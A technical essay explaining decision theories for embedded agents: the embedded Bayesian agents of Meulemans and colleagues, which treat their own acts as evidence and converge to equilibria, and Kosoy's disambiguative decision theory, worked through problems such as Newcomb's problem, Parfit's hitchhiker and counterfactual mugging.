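Bayesian agents give each hypothesis about the world a probability at the outset and revise these probabilities as evidence comes in. They therefore start with beliefs about what their acts lead to, which can give them a reason to avoid a dangerous act without ever trying it, and some basis for a decision they will face only once. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study Bayesian agents whose hypotheses also cover the agents themselves. Each hypothesis is a *universe*, which gives probabilities for everything the agent does and observes. An agent considering an act asks which universes it would probably be living in if it performed that act. Some of them contain other agents that resemble it, so its act is evidence about what they do. It never has to suppose that anyone's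 program returns something other than what it actually returns.

### Evidence from the next act or from the whole plan

These agents choose by a rule from *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015), which extended the two theories from single choices to long series of choices. The paper's agent alternates between acting and receiving a *percept*, which is whatever it observes after the act, including how well things went. A hidden state of the world can influence both its acts and its percepts. For example, looking at cat pictures online may be both a way of procrastinating and a sign of bad air in the room.

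In a series of choices, an agent has a plan for its later acts, and that plan might be evidence too. This gives EDT two natural extensions. Let h be the history so far, a the next act, e the next percept and π the agent's policy. The *action-evidential* value of an act uses only that act as evidence:

V(h, a) = Σₑ P(e | h, a) · [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

The *policy-evidential* value also uses the rest of the plan:

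V(h, a) = Σₑ P(e | h, a, later acts follow π) · [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

In both lines, V(h, a, e) is the value of following π from then on. The two versions agree when only one decision remains. CDT has only one natural extension, because intervening on a later act does not change the probability of anything earlier.

Everitt and colleagues also require *time consistency*. After every possible history, the policy must choose the act with the highest value given that history, so an agent cannot adopt a plan that it would later want to abandon.

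Meulemans and colleagues use the action-evidential version, partly because it allows new forms of cooperation and partly because machine-learning models already estimate ordinary conditional probabilities. They don't use the policy-evidential version or FDT because they consider them hard to formalise for agents that act repeatedly.

### Learning about a universe by acting in it

The agent begins with a probability w(λ) for each universe λ. Averaging the universes with these weights gives its overall prediction, ρ. When it considers an act a after a history h, it first updates on the act and then predicts the percept:

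w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

ρ(e | h, a) = Σ_λ w(λ | h, a) · λ(e | h, a)

The first line raises the weight of universes in which the agent was likely to perform *a*. A conventional Bayesian agent skips this step, because its hypotheses describe only its surroundings and it revises them only when it observes something.

Suppose the agent is about to play one round of a prisoner's dilemma against a stranger, and gives equal probability to two universes. In the first, each player cooperates with a probability of 90%, independently of the other. In the second, each cooperates with a probability of 10%. Neither player's act affects the other's in either universe. But if the agent cooperates, it is 90% likely to be in the first universe, so the probability that the stranger cooperates is

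0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

If the agent defects, the same calculation gives an 18% chance that the stranger cooperates. A conventional Bayesian agent puts that chance at 50% whether it cooperates or defects itself. The agent's own act is evidence about the stranger's only because the agent is uncertain which universe it is in.

An *embedded best response* is a policy that maximises expected reward when the policy supplies the acts and ρ supplies the percepts:

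ρ^π(history) = Πₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) · ρ(eₜ | hₜ, aₜ)

The policy has to be the best one after every history. The formula also requires ρ to give every act a positive probability, a condition Meulemans and colleagues call a *grain of uncertainty*. Including one universe in which everything happens at random ensures this. The agent therefore has probabilities for its own options while it deliberates, which Levi thought impossible.

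### How alike the players have to be

Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Let q be the probability that the other player does the same as the agent, whether the agent cooperates or defects.

Cooperate: q × 3 + (1 − q) × 0 = 3q

Defect: q × 1 + (1 − q) × 5 = 5 − 4q

Cooperating is better when 3q is greater than 5 − 4q, which happens when q is above 5/7, or about 71%. Against the stranger, q is 82%, so cooperating is worth 2.46 and defecting 1.72, and the agent cooperates. A causal agent who thinks the stranger has a 50% chance of cooperating values cooperating at 1.5 and defecting at 3, so it defects.

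Cooperation can be better even when the other player is probably not an exact copy of the agent. If the other player is an exact copy with probability p, and is otherwise equally likely to cooperate or defect whatever the agent does, then the probability that both make the same choice is q = ½ + p/2. Cooperation is better once p is above 3/7, or about 43%.

Meulemans and colleagues show how two copies could discover that they are alike. The copies play round after round but care only about the current one, so neither is trying to build a reputation. Each begins with a probability α that the other is a copy and 1 − α that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same prior. Let m be the probability that a policy drawn at random would have defected in every round so far, given that its opponent did too. If both players have always defected, then

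P(copy) = α / (α + (1 − α) × m)

In this example, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Cooperating therefore lowers an agent's payoff by 1, but if the other agent is a copy, it cooperates too, which adds 2. The agent therefore cooperates once P(copy) is above one half. As the rounds go by, m falls towards the share of policies that would defect for ever. If that share is 25%, agents with α above 20% eventually start cooperating and never stop, while the rest defect for ever.

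Oddly, a long run of mutual defection persuades the two agents to cooperate. The run is evidence that they think alike, which gives an evidential agent a reason to cooperate. The result depends on the prior, and the second pair of agents ends up with the worse outcome even though nothing they observe contradicts their beliefs.

### Equilibria for agents that resemble each other

In a *Nash equilibrium*, each player's policy is a best reply to the other players' actual policies, which she holds fixed when she considers changing her own. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma played once.

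Meulemans and colleagues replace the best reply with an embedded best response. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its own beliefs, and those beliefs give the correct probabilities for the histories that the agents' policies produce. Mutual cooperation between twins can be such an equilibrium. Each agent believes that the other cooperates exactly when it does, so each cooperates, and what they observe agrees with their beliefs.

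An agent that is certain to cooperate gives defection a probability of zero, so its beliefs about what would follow defection need a separate definition. Meulemans and colleagues define them as a limit, using a sequence of beliefs that approach the agent's actual beliefs but give every act a positive probability. Suppose each belief in the sequence gives a small probability to mutual defection and the rest to mutual cooperation. The other player then defects whenever the agent does, so with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting is worth 1 and cooperating 3. But if the small probability goes instead to the agent defecting alone, defecting is worth 5 and cooperation is no longer a best response. Both sequences approach certainty of mutual cooperation, and the agent never defects, so it cannot find out which limit is right.

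This gap matters because the model assumes that the players act independently given the history. If an agent had a positive probability of cooperating and a positive probability of defecting, its beliefs would have to match the actual frequencies. Its act would then be no evidence about the other player's, and it would do better by defecting. An agent that cooperates in an exact equilibrium of the single-round game therefore does so with certainty, and the two players' acts are connected only through its beliefs about defecting, which it never does.

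The *embedded equilibrium* removes some of this freedom. All the agents share one probability distribution over the universes that nature or a designer allows, and they use it to work out what would follow an act of probability zero. For twins, the distribution might allow only universes in which both act alike, and mutual cooperation is then an embedded equilibrium. If the distribution instead holds the other players' policies fixed, the embedded equilibria are the Nash equilibria. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective equilibrium, but some subjective equilibria produce behaviour that no embedded equilibrium does.

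The shared distribution serves much the same purpose as FDT's graph of logical dependence. Its advantage is that it is an ordinary probability distribution over possible universes, so nobody has to reason from a contradiction. But somebody still has to supply it, and the definition of the equilibrium does not determine which distribution is correct.

Both definitions were inspired by Wolfgang Spohn's earlier concept of a *dependency equilibrium*, which is a single joint distribution over everyone's acts. Every act a player might perform must maximise her expected utility conditional on that act, and Spohn uses limits for acts of probability zero. Mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium, and so are some mixtures. Suppose both players cooperate with probability 5/14, both defect with probability 5/14, and each is the lone defector with probability 1/7. Whatever a player does, the other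 matches her with probability 5/7, so both acts are worth 15/7, or about 2.14. This mixture is not a subjective embedded equilibrium, because the players' acts are correlated in fact and not only in their beliefs. Spohn can allow such correlations because he allows causal links between the players' processes of deciding.

Robert Aumann's *correlated equilibrium*, a standard concept in game theory, also lets players' acts vary together, because each player receives a private signal from a common source. But a player who considers ignoring her signal still expects the others to follow theirs, so she defects in the prisoner's dilemma.

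### The convergence theorem

The main theorem concerns agents that play embedded best responses in an infinitely repeated game, where each sees what everyone did and knows its own payoffs. It requires a *grain of truth*, meaning that each agent assigns the actual universe a positive prior probability. A slightly weaker condition is enough, under which the probability an agent predicts for any history is never less than some fixed fraction of the true probability. Then, for any ε > 0, there is a time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, the agents' policies and beliefs form a subjective embedded equilibrium to within ε, meaning that their predictions about the whole future differ from the true probabilities by at most ε. If all the agents also have the same prior, their behaviour comes arbitrarily close to that of an approximate embedded equilibrium.

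The proof relies on a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, which implies that a Bayesian predictor with a grain of truth eventually predicts as well as someone who knows the truth. A related result limits the total error. If the true universe has a prior probability of one in a thousand, the agent's expected prediction error over its whole life, measured as information, is at most about ten bits. Since the universe includes the agent, the agent also comes to predict its own acts accurately.

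Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that conventional Bayesian agents whose beliefs contain a grain of truth approach a Nash equilibrium in repeated games. Meulemans and colleagues recover that result for agents whose beliefs about themselves are independent of their beliefs about everyone else. For other agents, their theorem guarantees accurate predictions but not good outcomes, and it is consistent with both permanent defection and permanent cooperation.

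The guarantee is weaker still when agents see only part of what happens and must learn what rewards their acts bring. Meulemans and colleagues prove convergence to a version of the subjective equilibrium that allows for private information. But they also prove that, in this setting, *any* combination of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some choice of beliefs. An agent may be convinced that any departure from its policy would be disastrous, so it never departs from it and never learns that it was wrong.

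This can happen to conventional agents too, but evidential reasoning adds another cause. An embedded agent may believe that departing from its habits would be evidence that it lives in a bad universe, as the agent in Soares and Fallenstein's example took an unusual act to be evidence of damage by cosmic rays. The inductive agents of Oesterheld and colleagues escape such traps because they must test rival hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues leave open how their agents could explore without risking disaster.

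Conventional agents can also cooperate in the same general setting. If such an agent gives enough weight to the hypothesis that its surroundings copy whatever it does, it cooperates because it thinks this *causes* the other player to cooperate. Two such agents can cooperate forever without observing anything that contradicts the hypothesis, so cooperation alone does not show that an agent reasons evidentially. The embedded agent's reason for cooperating is better, because the other player really is similar to it, whereas the conventional agent is wrong to think that its act causes the other player's.

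### Reflective oracles

A grain of truth is hard to guarantee when the world contains other agents of the same kind. Suppose two agents each have a list of policies the other might follow. Each works out its best policy, which may not be on the other's list. Adding the first agent's policy to the second agent's list changes the second agent's beliefs and may change its best policy, which then has to go on the first agent's list, and so on.

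AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, has this problem even though it considers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, giving more weight to simpler ones. No such program can carry out AIXI's own planning, so its hypotheses don't include a world with a second AIXI.

The solution uses an *oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions no program can answer. One can ask a *reflective oracle* whether a given program outputs 1 on a given input with probability greater than p, even if that program consults the same oracle. This seems to allow a paradox. A program could ask whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, and then do the opposite. If the oracle answers yes, the program outputs 0, and if the oracle answers no, the program outputs 1, so either answer is wrong.

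A reflective oracle avoids the paradox because it may answer at random, but only when the probability is exactly p. If it answers this program by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, so the random answer is allowed. Benya Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 that an oracle can meet this standard for all programs at once.

An agent can find a probability as precisely as it likes by asking the oracle about different values of p. Two players who would never finish simulating each other can both consult the oracle instead, because its answers already account for each player predicting the other. Meulemans and colleagues adapt earlier work on AIXI to show that a program with access to a reflective oracle can average over all universes that such programs generate, and can compute an embedded best response to that average. Any universe made up of these agents and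 an environment that such a program can run is therefore one of the universes they average over. All the agents then have a grain of truth, so the convergence theorem for the general setting applies to them.

Reflective oracles treat programs that never produce an output as if they did, with probabilities that may be arbitrary. To avoid this, Meulemans and colleagues construct an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*, which answers questions about the agents' shared prediction ρ and leaves such programs out. Their construction requires all the agents to have the same prior. It also limits how many times they can consult the oracle before each act, so they can look only a limited number of steps ahead.

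An agent that looks a few steps ahead uses its beliefs about its own policy to predict what it will do afterwards. Meulemans and colleagues show that if the number of steps stays fixed, the agent can fail to learn to act as if it planned without limit. This can happen even when the agent has a grain of truth and improvements in its behaviour become part of its prediction of itself. The agents do converge if the number of steps grows without limit and the calculations become ever more precise.

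### Why simpler universes contain similar agents

The probability that an agent assigns to facing a copy of itself depends on its prior. Meulemans and colleagues use a simplicity prior, which gives a universe a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits, describing a universe with two copies of the agent takes only slightly more, because the description can reuse the program. Describing a universe with two unrelated agents, each with a program of that length, takes about 2,000 bits.

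They measure how far a universe's agent and environment resemble each other by comparing the weight of the pair with the product of their separate weights. Under the simplicity prior, this is roughly the number of bits that one saves by describing the two together:

similarity ≈ K(agent) + K(environment) − K(universe) + constant

They prove that the agent's beliefs about itself and its environment are never independent under such a prior, whichever programming language is used to measure length. For some pairs, the similarity is arbitrarily large. An agent that favours simple hypotheses therefore treats its acts as evidence about its surroundings without needing a separate assumption to do so.

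It is less clear that such an agent will cooperate, because the theorem establishes that some connection exists but not that it is strong enough for cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that the saving in length justifies a high initial probability α of facing a copy. But the comparison above is with one particular stranger, and the weights of the very many possible strangers add up. If "run the same program again" takes 5 bits and the strangers' combined weight is close to 1, the copy has about 1/32 of their weight, and α is only about 3%. In the example of the repeated game, the copies would then learn to cooperate only if policies that defect forever had less than about 1/32 of the prior. "Always defect" is a very short program, so it could easily have more.

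### What no program can compute

No program can implement a reflective oracle. The best known result is that a program can approximate the answers of some reflective oracles ever more closely, but can never tell how close it is. The agents are therefore uncomputable too, and a real program could only approximate them. Meulemans and colleagues expect that such a program would probably lose the grain of truth, in which case the theorem would no longer apply. They do not know whether its predictions would be slightly or much worse.

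All the agents also have to use the same oracle. More than one set of answers can be consistent, so the shared oracle coordinates the agents before they interact. Two programs that different people wrote separately have no shared oracle to coordinate them, and finding a substitute is an open problem.

The theory therefore proves that mutual prediction can be consistent, but it doesn't provide a procedure for achieving it. The proof is still useful because earlier evidential theories took the agent's conditional probabilities as given, and critics could reasonably doubt that an agent could have coherent probabilities about a world that contains both itself and others predicting it.

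### What follows for Parfit's hitchhiker

Meulemans and colleagues argue that CDT is right for an agent separate from the world it models, because its acts intervene on that world from outside. They argue that an embedded agent's deliberation is part of how the world normally unfolds, so cutting the links between its act and everything else, as CDT does, throws away evidence. They say their theory captures some of the ideas behind FDT without using logical counterfactuals.

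The description fits the twins, but the theory is a rigorous form of EDT and shares its weaknesses. The argument about discarded evidence shows that conditioning gives better predictions, but not that an agent should always act on them, since the owner who pays in XOR blackmail may predict everything correctly. The agent also updates on all its observations before it chooses, so it acts differently from an FDT agent in Parfit's hitchhiker.

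Suppose the traveller in the desert thinks she is equally likely to pay or to refuse if she reaches town. The driver's predictions are 99% accurate, so she puts her chance of a ride at 50%. As before, paying costs $1,000 and dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000.

| Plan for town | Using only the next act as evidence | Using the whole plan as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$500,500 | −$10,990 |
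| Refuse | −$500,000 | −$990,000 |

An action-evidential traveller uses the first column. Her plan for town is not evidence about the driver's judgement, so planning to pay looks $500 worse even in the desert, and she refuses to pay in town.

The second column contains the same figures that lead an FDT agent to pay, but a policy-evidential traveller who follows the rule of Everitt and colleagues still refuses. Time consistency requires her policy to specify the best act after every history, including the one in which she has already reached town, where paying only loses her $1,000. She therefore cannot adopt the plan to pay, even though it looks good from the desert. She does foresee that she will refuse, so if she could crawl to town at a cost equivalent to $700,000, she would do so, whereas the action-evidential traveller would wait for the driver and expect to lose only $500,000.

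After enough trips, the action-evidential traveller would correct her forecast and learn that she refuses to pay and that drivers leave her behind. But once in town, she would have a reason to pay only if she expected to be stranded again. Paying would then be evidence that she is someone who pays, and so that the next driver will judge her honest. That evidence would be worth the $1,000 if it raised her chance of a future ride by more than a tenth of a percentage point. She would refuse on her last trip. To pay even then, she would have to be updateless, which the requirement of time consistency rules out.

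## Kosoy's disambiguative decision theory

The traveller would pay on her last trip only if she chose a whole policy while still in the desert and kept to it in town. At the Agent Foundations 2025 conference at Carnegie Mellon University, Vanessa Kosoy presented *disambiguative decision theory* (DDT), which evaluates whole policies before the agent observes anything. DDT comes out of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in which an agent's belief is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one.

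### Beliefs that leave probabilities open

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) introduces such beliefs with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Half the balls in urn I are red and half are black. Urn II contains red and black balls in an unknown proportion. A bet pays $100 if the agent correctly predicts the colour of the ball drawn. A Bayesian with no reason to favour either colour gives red a probability of 50% in both urns, so every bet is worth $50. Many people nevertheless prefer urn I, whichever colour they have to bet on.

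This preference makes sense if the agent allows any probability of red in urn II between, say, 30% and 70%, and values each bet by its lowest expected payoff. Each bet on urn II is then worth $30, while each bet on urn I is still worth $50. The agent's belief about urn II is a *credal set*, a closed set of probability distributions that contains every mixture of its members. *Ambiguity and awareness* describes using multiple priors, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), as the standard way to treat such cases in decision theory.

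Kosoy uses these sets for a different reason. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, Kosoy presents infra-Bayesianism as a way to study learners whose hypotheses may not include the true environment. Kosoy had told AXRP (2021) that an agent that reasons about itself soon runs into this difficulty, because it cannot have a perfect model of itself. Meulemans and colleagues avoid the difficulty with an oracle that no program can implement. A set of distributions is another way to avoid it, because the set can be accurate without being complete. For example, "It rains on at least 70% of days with a front" may be true of Ana's town without specifying how often it rains on other days.

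### Counting only what a policy allows

Let x be a complete outcome, including everything the agent observes and does, and let L(x) be its loss, a number that is never negative and is lower for better outcomes. For each policy π, let C_π be the set of outcomes in which the agent's behaviour is consistent with π. The agent's belief is a set Θ of distributions θ. The score of a policy is

score(π) = max over θ in Θ of Σ θ(x) · L(x), summed over the outcomes x in C_π

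and the agent chooses the policy with the lowest score. In words, it assumes the worst distribution in the set, but counts only outcomes in which it behaves as π requires.

An evidential agent who conditioned on π would also discard the other outcomes, but would then scale up the probabilities of those that remain. A DDT agent does not scale them up, so each discarded outcome counts as a loss of zero. Kosoy interprets the missing probability as the probability of a contradiction. (The full theory also lets Θ contain *contributions*, which are like distributions except that their probabilities may add up to less than 1. Kosoy calls a suitable set of them a supracontribution.)

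In counterfactual mugging, the predictor asks the agent for $100 if a coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, the agent gets $10,000, but only if the predictor foresaw that it would pay on tails. Loss is measured from the best result, so it is 0 if the agent gets the reward, 10,000 if it neither gets nor pays anything, and 10,100 if it pays. The agent's belief contains two probability distributions and their mixtures.

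| | Heads (probability ½) | Tails (probability ½) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor expects payment | reward, loss 0 | agent pays, loss 10,100 |
| Predictor expects refusal | no reward, loss 10,000 | agent refuses, loss 10,000 |

On heads, nobody asks the agent for anything, so the outcomes are consistent with both policies. When the agent evaluates paying or refusing, it leaves out the outcome where it does the other.

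Pay: max(½ × 0 + ½ × 10,100, ½ × 10,000) = max(5,050, 5,000) = 5,050

Refuse: max(½ × 10,000 + ½ × 10,000, ½ × 0) = max(10,000, 0) = 10,000

The agent therefore pays. Mixtures of the two distributions do not change this, because the loss under a mixture always lies between the losses under its parts. Each row of the table coherently describes how things might be, so the agent never has to suppose that its program returns something it does not return. The theory gets its name because the belief is ambiguous about which policy the agent has, and evaluating a policy removes the ambiguity.

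That ambiguity is essential. Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor has a single probability distribution as its belief, and is 99.99% sure that it will one-box. Compared with the $1,001,000 it might have had, it loses $1,000 if it takes only the opaque box and finds it full, and $1,000,000 if it takes both and finds the opaque box empty. One-boxing scores 0.9999 × 1,000, or about 1,000, and two-boxing scores 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100. The lower score wins, so the agent takes both boxes, but only because it was so sure that it wouldn't, much as it would under the chicken rule. If the belief also contains a distribution in which the agent certainly takes both boxes, two-boxing scores 1,000,000 and the agent takes only the opaque box.

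A DDT agent should therefore have no precise probability for its own policy, which is close to what Levi wanted. Levi's agent had trouble believing that her twin would do as she does, but a DDT agent can believe this because its own act and its twin's match in every distribution in its set.

### When the theory agrees with FDT

To compare the theories, Kosoy represents FDT by a rule that assigns each policy π a distribution P_π, which describes what would happen if the agent's function returned π. An FDT agent chooses the policy π with the lowest expected loss under P_π. The corresponding DDT agent's set contains all these distributions but doesn't record which policy each one belongs to.

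Kosoy calls a problem *formally causal* if any two policies give the same probabilities to all the outcomes that are consistent with both. In such problems, DDT and FDT agree. When DDT evaluates a policy π under another policy's distribution, it counts only outcomes consistent with both policies, and these have the same probabilities as under P_π. Because no loss is negative, their contribution to the expected loss cannot exceed the whole expected loss under P_π. The worst case for π is therefore P_π itself, and the score of π is its ordinary expected loss.

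Newcomb's problem is formally causal in this sense because no outcome is consistent with both one-boxing and two-boxing. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxing has an expected loss of 11,000 and two-boxing 990,000, so the DDT agent takes one box. It also cooperates with its twin in the prisoner's dilemma. EDT agrees with FDT on all formally causal problems that have a clear sequence of decision points. CDT also agrees on these problems if the outcome each policy would have does not depend on which policy the agent actually has. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent thinks it does, because her actual policy has already determined what is in the opaque box.

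The absent-minded driver cannot tell apart the two intersections on his route. His problem is formally causal but has no clear sequence of decision points. Kosoy lets him toss one coin at each intersection. Driving on only if the coin lands heads has an average payoff of 1.25, compared with 1 for always driving on and 0 for always exiting, so FDT and DDT both recommend the coin. An evidential driver would first need a theory of how likely he is to be at each intersection.

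Counterfactual mugging is not formally causal, because the outcome "heads and a reward" is consistent with both a policy of paying and a policy of refusing, but is only possible under the policy of paying. It does meet a weaker condition that Kosoy calls *pseudocausality*, which requires two policies to have the same distribution over outcomes if everything that could happen under one is also consistent with the other. Informally, nothing may depend on what the agent would do in a situation that it has no chance of facing. In counterfactual mugging, the agent has an even chance of being asked to pay, so the condition allows its policy to affect its reward.

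An even weaker condition, *stability*, takes the agent's losses into account. A problem is stable if it has a policy P that is best by FDT's standard, and every policy whose possible outcomes are all consistent with P is just as good. Every pseudocausal problem is stable.

Kosoy's main theorem is that if a stable problem repeats often enough, DDT and FDT agree about the repeated problem. Kosoy does not consider the need for repetition a serious drawback, because an agent has to face a problem many times to learn about it anyway.

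### XOR blackmail and the transparent boxes

In XOR blackmail, a truthful letter links the owner's payment to the absence of termites. The problem is pseudocausal, and DDT gives the right answer even if the problem is not repeated. The scores below assume a 1% risk of termites. The second figure in each pair comes from the distribution for the other policy, leaving out the outcome in which the letter arrives.

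Pay: max(0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000, 0.99 × 0) = 10,990

Refuse: max(0.01 × 1,000,000, 0.01 × 1,000,000) = 10,000

The DDT agent keeps its money, as causal and functional agents do. The scores equal the expected losses before any letter arrives.

Transparent Newcomb is harder for DDT, and the result depends on which situation the predictor considers. In one version, she leaves the million out only if she predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing an empty one. Kosoy assumes that the agent always takes both if it sees two full boxes. The best policy is then to refuse the $1,000 if the other box is empty. An agent with this policy always finds both boxes full and leaves with $1,001,000, so it never has to refuse the $1,000. DDT gives this policy a score of 0 and the alternative a score of 1,000,000. The problem is stable but not pseudocausal, since finding both boxes full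 and taking them is consistent with either policy.

In the more familiar version, the prediction is about what the agent would do if it saw two full boxes. Here Kosoy assumes that the agent takes both boxes if the larger prize is missing.

Leave the $1,000: max(1,000, 1,000,000) = 1,000,000

Take both: max(1,000,000, 0) = 1,000,000

DDT is indifferent. An agent that would take both boxes always finds one of them empty, and finding it empty is also consistent with a policy of leaving the $1,000. The worst case for the better policy is therefore that the predictor has mistaken the agent for one with the worse policy. Nothing the agent does will contradict this, however often it plays. The problem is not stable, so the theorem does not apply. EDT gives no verdict either, because no agent can see two full boxes and then take both, so the evidential value of doing so is undefined.

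Kosoy notes that DDT does strictly worse than FDT in some variants. For example, suppose the agent may also walk away with $20,000 before it sees the boxes. Walking away has a loss of 981,000, which is lower than 1,000,000, so the DDT agent takes the $20,000. An FDT agent stays and gets $1,000,000.

A little noise makes the problem pseudocausal. Suppose the predictor mistakenly puts in the million 1% of the time for agents who would take both boxes. Without the offer of $20,000, both policies score 990,000 in a single round, so DDT is still indifferent between them. Over several rounds, the worst case for leaving the $1,000 is that the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes and never puts in the million by mistake. If she did put it in, the agent would see two full boxes and leave the $1,000, contradicting her prediction. A long run without mistakes is improbable, so the score per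 round for leaving the $1,000 falls to 980,100 over two rounds, about 37,000 over a thousand and 1,000 over a hundred thousand. Always taking both boxes still scores 990,000 per round.

Kosoy thinks that real problems always contain some noise of this kind. An agent is never completely sure what problem it faces, and if it saw something it had thought impossible, it should conclude that it was facing a different problem. This is a reasonable defence of pseudocausality, but the number of rounds needed can be very large. If the agent can walk away with $20,000 each time, leaving the $1,000 becomes the better policy after two rounds when the predictor errs 1% of the time, but only after about 19,000 rounds when she errs one time in a million.

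Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure as the noisy problem. If the driver is right 99% of the time, a single trip scores 990,000 whether the traveller pays in town or refuses, so DDT does not favour paying. Repetition is an awkward remedy here, because a traveller who is left in the desert dies and cannot make another trip.

### Playing against what one would have done

In the *self-prisoner's dilemma*, a predictor tosses a coin and shows the agent the result. The agent then cooperates or defects, and its opponent's move is the one the agent would have made if the coin had landed the other way. With the payoffs used for the twins, an agent that cooperates on both results gets $1,000,000 and one that defects on both gets $1,000. An agent that cooperates only on heads gets nothing on heads and $1,001,000 on tails.

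Causal and evidential agents defect regardless of what they believe about themselves. Once an agent has seen heads, its act neither affects what it would have done on tails nor provides evidence about it, whereas a twin's act is evidence about what the other twin does.

DDT gives a score of 1,000,000 to defecting on both results and 500,500 to each of the other three policies. In the worst case for always cooperating, the predictor expects the agent to defect on one of the results. Half the time, the coin shows the other result and the agent loses 1,001,000. The rest of the time, the coin shows the result on which the predictor expects defection, and the agent contradicts her by cooperating. Each further round in which the predictor is wrong about the agent halves the probability that nothing contradicts her. Always cooperating scores 50,500 over ten rounds and 1,000, its true loss, over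 a thousand rounds. The problem is pseudocausal, so DDT ends up recommending cooperation, as FDT does.

A DDT agent can also choose the wrong policy outright when there is only one round. In another of Kosoy's examples, the agent again sees the result of a coin toss and then presses button A, B or C. Button C always pays $3. Buttons A and B pay $4 if the predictor expects the agent to press the same button on the other result, and nothing otherwise. An FDT agent presses A on both results, or B on both, and gets $4. If losses are measured from $4, always pressing A scores 2 and always pressing C scores 1, so a DDT agent presses C. Over three or more rounds, always pressing A scores better.

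Causal and evidential agents can keep pressing C forever. Such an agent presses A only if it is more than 75% confident that it would also have pressed A on the other result. An agent that expects to press C will therefore press C, which confirms its expectation.

### Learning agents

Kosoy argues that ordinary reinforcement learners, which adjust their behaviour according to the rewards they receive, generally fail to reach the best possible reward in repeated Newcomb-like problems. An infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches it if the problem is pseudocausal and is among the learner's hypotheses. The result sets a standard for learners but does not supply a practical algorithm that meets it.

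*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports a small implementation. Its agent faces Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box, and chooses a probability p of taking only the opaque box. A predictor of accuracy α reads that probability and predicts one-boxing with probability

p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α)

At α = 0.5 the predictor is guessing, and at α = 1 she predicts one-boxing exactly as often as the agent one-boxes. The agent chose the best policy at every level of accuracy. A predictor with α = 1 is the kind that led Bell and colleagues' learners to take both boxes. The comparison favors the infra-Bayesian agent, however, because the experimenters gave it a model of the problem with all the rewards filled in. The test shows that a program can carry out the rule, but not that it can discover the predictor for itself.

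### Adding a constant to every loss

Adding the same amount to every possible loss doesn't change the choices of causal, evidential or functional agents that minimise expected loss, but it can change a DDT agent's choice. A discarded outcome still counts as zero after the addition, so discarding it makes a larger difference than before. The transparent boxes problem illustrates this when it has a 1% error rate, a single round and the option of walking away with $20,000.

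| Added to every loss | Leave the $1,000 | Take both boxes | Walk away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990,000 | 990,000 | 981,000 |
| 2,000,000 | 2,970,000 | 2,990,000 | 2,981,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 100,001,000 | 100,990,000 | 100,981,000 |

The agent walks away in the first row and leaves the $1,000 in the other two rows, although nothing that matters to it has changed. Kosoy suspects that learning makes some dependence on where zero is set inevitable, because learning theory needs limits on the size of losses, but has not worked out an argument. This dependence looks like a serious defect for a one-time decision, because nothing in the problem determines where zero should be. It matters less for stable problems that repeat many times, where DDT agrees with FDT.

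In the last row, the scores differ by the same amounts as FDT's expected losses. As the constant grows without limit, DDT becomes what Kosoy calls *idealised disambiguative decision theory* (IDDT). For each policy, an IDDT agent considers only the distributions that give the most probability to outcomes consistent with that policy, and takes the worst expected loss among them. Adding a constant then has no effect on the choice. In a stable problem, every policy that is best under IDDT is also best under FDT, without any repetition. In a pseudocausal problem, the two theories have the same best policies.

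Kosoy still prefers DDT, because IDDT's verdicts depend discontinuously on probabilities. Under IDDT, leaving the $1,000 in the transparent problem scores 1,000,000 if the predictor never errs, but only 1,000 if she errs once in a trillion trillion rounds. A learner can never collect enough evidence to distinguish an error rate of zero from every tiny positive one, so it could not learn which score was right.

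### Agents that have no use for commitments

Kosoy uses FDT as the standard of good choice in these comparisons, but also considers it ill-defined because it is unclear how to define logical counterfactuals rigorously. This makes agreement with FDT an odd reason to recommend a theory. Kosoy responds by restating the results in terms of whether an agent would want to bind itself in advance, a test that can be stated without FDT.

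A *precommitment game* is an ordinary decision problem with added options to commit to a policy before anything else happens. An agent that commits has no further decisions to make. A theory is *precommitment-stable* in a game if at least one of the policies it considers best involves no commitment. An agent following such a theory does not need to commit, because it can do just as well by choosing freely.

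EDT fails this test in XOR blackmail. Before any letter arrives, an owner who follows EDT and foresees that he will pay the blackmailer would spend up to $990 to commit himself to refusing. CDT fails it in Newcomb's problem, where a CDT agent would commit to taking one box if she could do so before the predictor studies her. A DDT agent doesn't need to commit in advance in either case.

Kosoy proved that EDT is precommitment-stable in formally causal games. Kosoy withdrew a first attempt at a similar result for CDT, then showed that CDT is stable when the commitment directly affects only the agent's own later decisions. This result doesn't cover Newcomb's problem, where the commitment also affects the prediction. The games covered by either result become pseudocausal when translated into DDT's terms, and DDT is stable in them without repetition. IDDT is stable in every pseudocausal game,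 and Kosoy expects a similar result for DDT when such games are repeated.

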